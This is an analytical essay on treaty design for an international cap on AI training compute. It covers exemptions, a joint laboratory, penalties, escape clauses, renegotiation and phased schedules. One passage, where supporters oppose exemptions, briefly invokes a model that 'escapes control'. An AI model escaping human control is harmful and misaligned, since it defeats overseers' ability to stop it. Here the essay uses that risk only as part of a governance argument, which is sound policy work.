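Exemptions make a strict cap less burdensome. MIRI's draft limits them to supervised work judged safe, such as medical technology. Other proposals would let one international laboratory train general-purpose models that nobody else may train. Among the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves runs above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bars everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium.

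One objection to exemptions is that every state would claim one. Once the technical body had allowed one country a large training run for drug discovery, it would struggle to refuse the next applicant. Japan's research whaling shows what can happen when governments grant exemptions to themselves. Under MIRI's plan the technical body would decide, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions. That would probably limit the number of exemptions, but no other country could veto American or Chinese projects.

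Some supporters of a cap reject all exemptions for powerful AI. They argue that nobody knows how to build it safely, so a model that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever trained it. An international laboratory should not attempt larger runs unless they are clearly safe, and if they are, states will want to carry them out themselves. Scholefield and colleagues also decided against exempting an international research institute.

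This argument is strongest for general-purpose models near the frontier. It is weaker for runs slightly above a cap that includes a safety margin, as MIRI's does. Many of those runs would probably be harmless, and inspectors could stop a run partway through. A joint laboratory could also lower the total risk by replacing several national runs with one, but only if members gave up their own runs. Finke doubts that they would, because a successful global project could become more powerful than any single member.

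### Computing and safe applications for members

A treaty can also make compliance more attractive by giving members something they would otherwise lack. MIRI's draft reserves large AI chip clusters for members. Companies would still own their chips after moving them to monitored sites, and could keep running existing models. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who handed them over voluntarily. Scher compares the arrangement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let states without nuclear weapons use nuclear power as a kind of compensation.

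Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet its safety standards, and that certified countries be required to restrict trade in AI products with the others. Scholefield and colleagues favour trade and the sharing of benefits over other incentives. They cite work by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. But governments sign trade treaties largely because they want more trade, so this finding is weak evidence that trade benefits would persuade them to give up frontier AI.

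Sharing technology is also risky. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in working order creates a similar problem, since a state that abandoned the treaty might be able to train a dangerous model before anyone could stop it. If the parties dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive arrangement because they thought governments would find it easier to accept.

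Benefits also do nothing to change a government's mind about the danger, and they would matter least to the United States and China.

### Penalties that grow with the breach

Penalties that rise with the size of the breach give an evader a reason to stay close to the cap, as the ten-developer example showed. Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The executive council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Any force would have to be proportionate to the threat.

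Two provisions weaken this progression. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so a developer that slightly exceeds 10^24 FLOP falls under the same suspicion as one that trains at 10^27. The council also decides by consensus, which would apparently let the United States or China block a ruling against itself. The other country could still act alone, but it might have to choose between doing nothing and sabotaging a nuclear power's computers.

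The parties to a cap could fix the penalties for breaches in advance, much as members of the World Trade Organization made the adoption of its rulings nearly automatic. A small breach might bring extra inspectors and a larger one the loss of chips. This would reassure governments that fear their rivals will escape punishment. But developers would also know exactly what the penalty for a small breach was, and some would decide to accept it and exceed the cap.

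### When flexibility keeps members in

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, argue for escape clauses, which let a government break its promise for a while if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand. In their model, countries set trade barriers year after year without knowing how much domestic pressure for protection they will face. Escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly, and if it is too large, they abandon the agreement when the pressure peaks.

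Suppose obeying a cap costs a government 10 billion dollars in a normal year and 40 billion in a bad year, when companies and generals demand a larger model. Leaving the treaty would cost it 30 billion a year in lost benefits. If a one-year exception to the cap costs 20 billion, the government obeys the cap in normal years and buys an exception in bad ones. It would buy an exception every year if the price were 5 billion, and leave the treaty in the first bad year if the price were 35 billion.

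Now suppose the government thinks the cap is far too strict, and complying would cost it 40 billion every year. It will buy an exception every year and never comply. Escape clauses therefore help with temporary pressure but do little about lasting disagreement over where the danger starts. They also suit trade better than AI, because a government can remove a tariff once the pressure passes, but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model after someone has copied it.

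A cap that can be raised may create the political pressure that its flexibility is meant to relieve. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* criticises the usual assumption that political pressure comes from outside the agreement, and models lobbying as partly a response to how governments design it. Companies that know a cap can rise have a reason to lobby for a rise. They also have a reason to keep their largest clusters ready, which makes others doubt that the cap will hold. Rigid rules attract lobbying too, but for leaving the agreement, as Japan eventually left the International Whaling Commission.

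The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied a different kind of flexibility, in which a treaty expires after a set period and the parties renegotiate it. She argues that this suits governments that do not yet know how they will fare under an agreement. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy and West Germany resisted a permanent commitment, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years, which helped to win members. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

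Her model also implies that renegotiation is worth less when the parties cannot tell how well the agreement is working. This could be a serious problem for a low cap, because the cap forbids the runs that would show whether it was too strict. MIRI's technical body would test models trained below the cap, which might show that the cap should be lowered but would reveal much less about whether it could safely be raised. Supervised runs slightly above the cap would provide some of the missing evidence, which is another argument for allowing a few.

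### Strict first or loose first

Suppose governments want a cap of 10^24 FLOP in force within two years. They could impose it at once and promise to raise it when the evidence allowed, or start at 10^26 and lower it in steps. The table is for a case where the largest runs today are near 3 × 10^27 and any change needs the consent of both leading powers.

| | Start at 10^24, raise later | Start at 10^26, lower to 10^24 |
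|---|---|---|
| First cut for a leading developer | 3,000-fold | 30-fold |
| Cap that remains if the leading powers disagree | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Who has to trust a promise | Governments that think the cap too strict | Governments that fear the danger |

The second route makes it easier for sceptics to sign, because they give up less at first and can see whether inspections work before they give up more. The 1982 whaling moratorium would make them wary of the first route, since it was supposed to be temporary and is still in force. The Montreal Protocol shows that parties can keep tightening a limit, though in that case chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

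If the cap starts loose, each reduction needs fresh consent from governments that may prefer to stop. They could reduce this problem by writing the whole schedule into the treaty, for example 10^26 in the first year, 10^25 in the second and 10^24 from the third, and allowing a pause only if both leading powers agreed. If they disagreed, the cap would fall as scheduled. The minimum-wage research suggests that developers might also comply better with reductions they could see coming.

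A loose initial cap is also less dangerous than it looks if it is still well below the frontier. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about three years to match today's largest runs, and by then this schedule would have made the cap a hundred times lower. A sudden leap in training methods could shorten that time, and the technical body would then need the emergency power in MIRI's draft to lower the cap at once.
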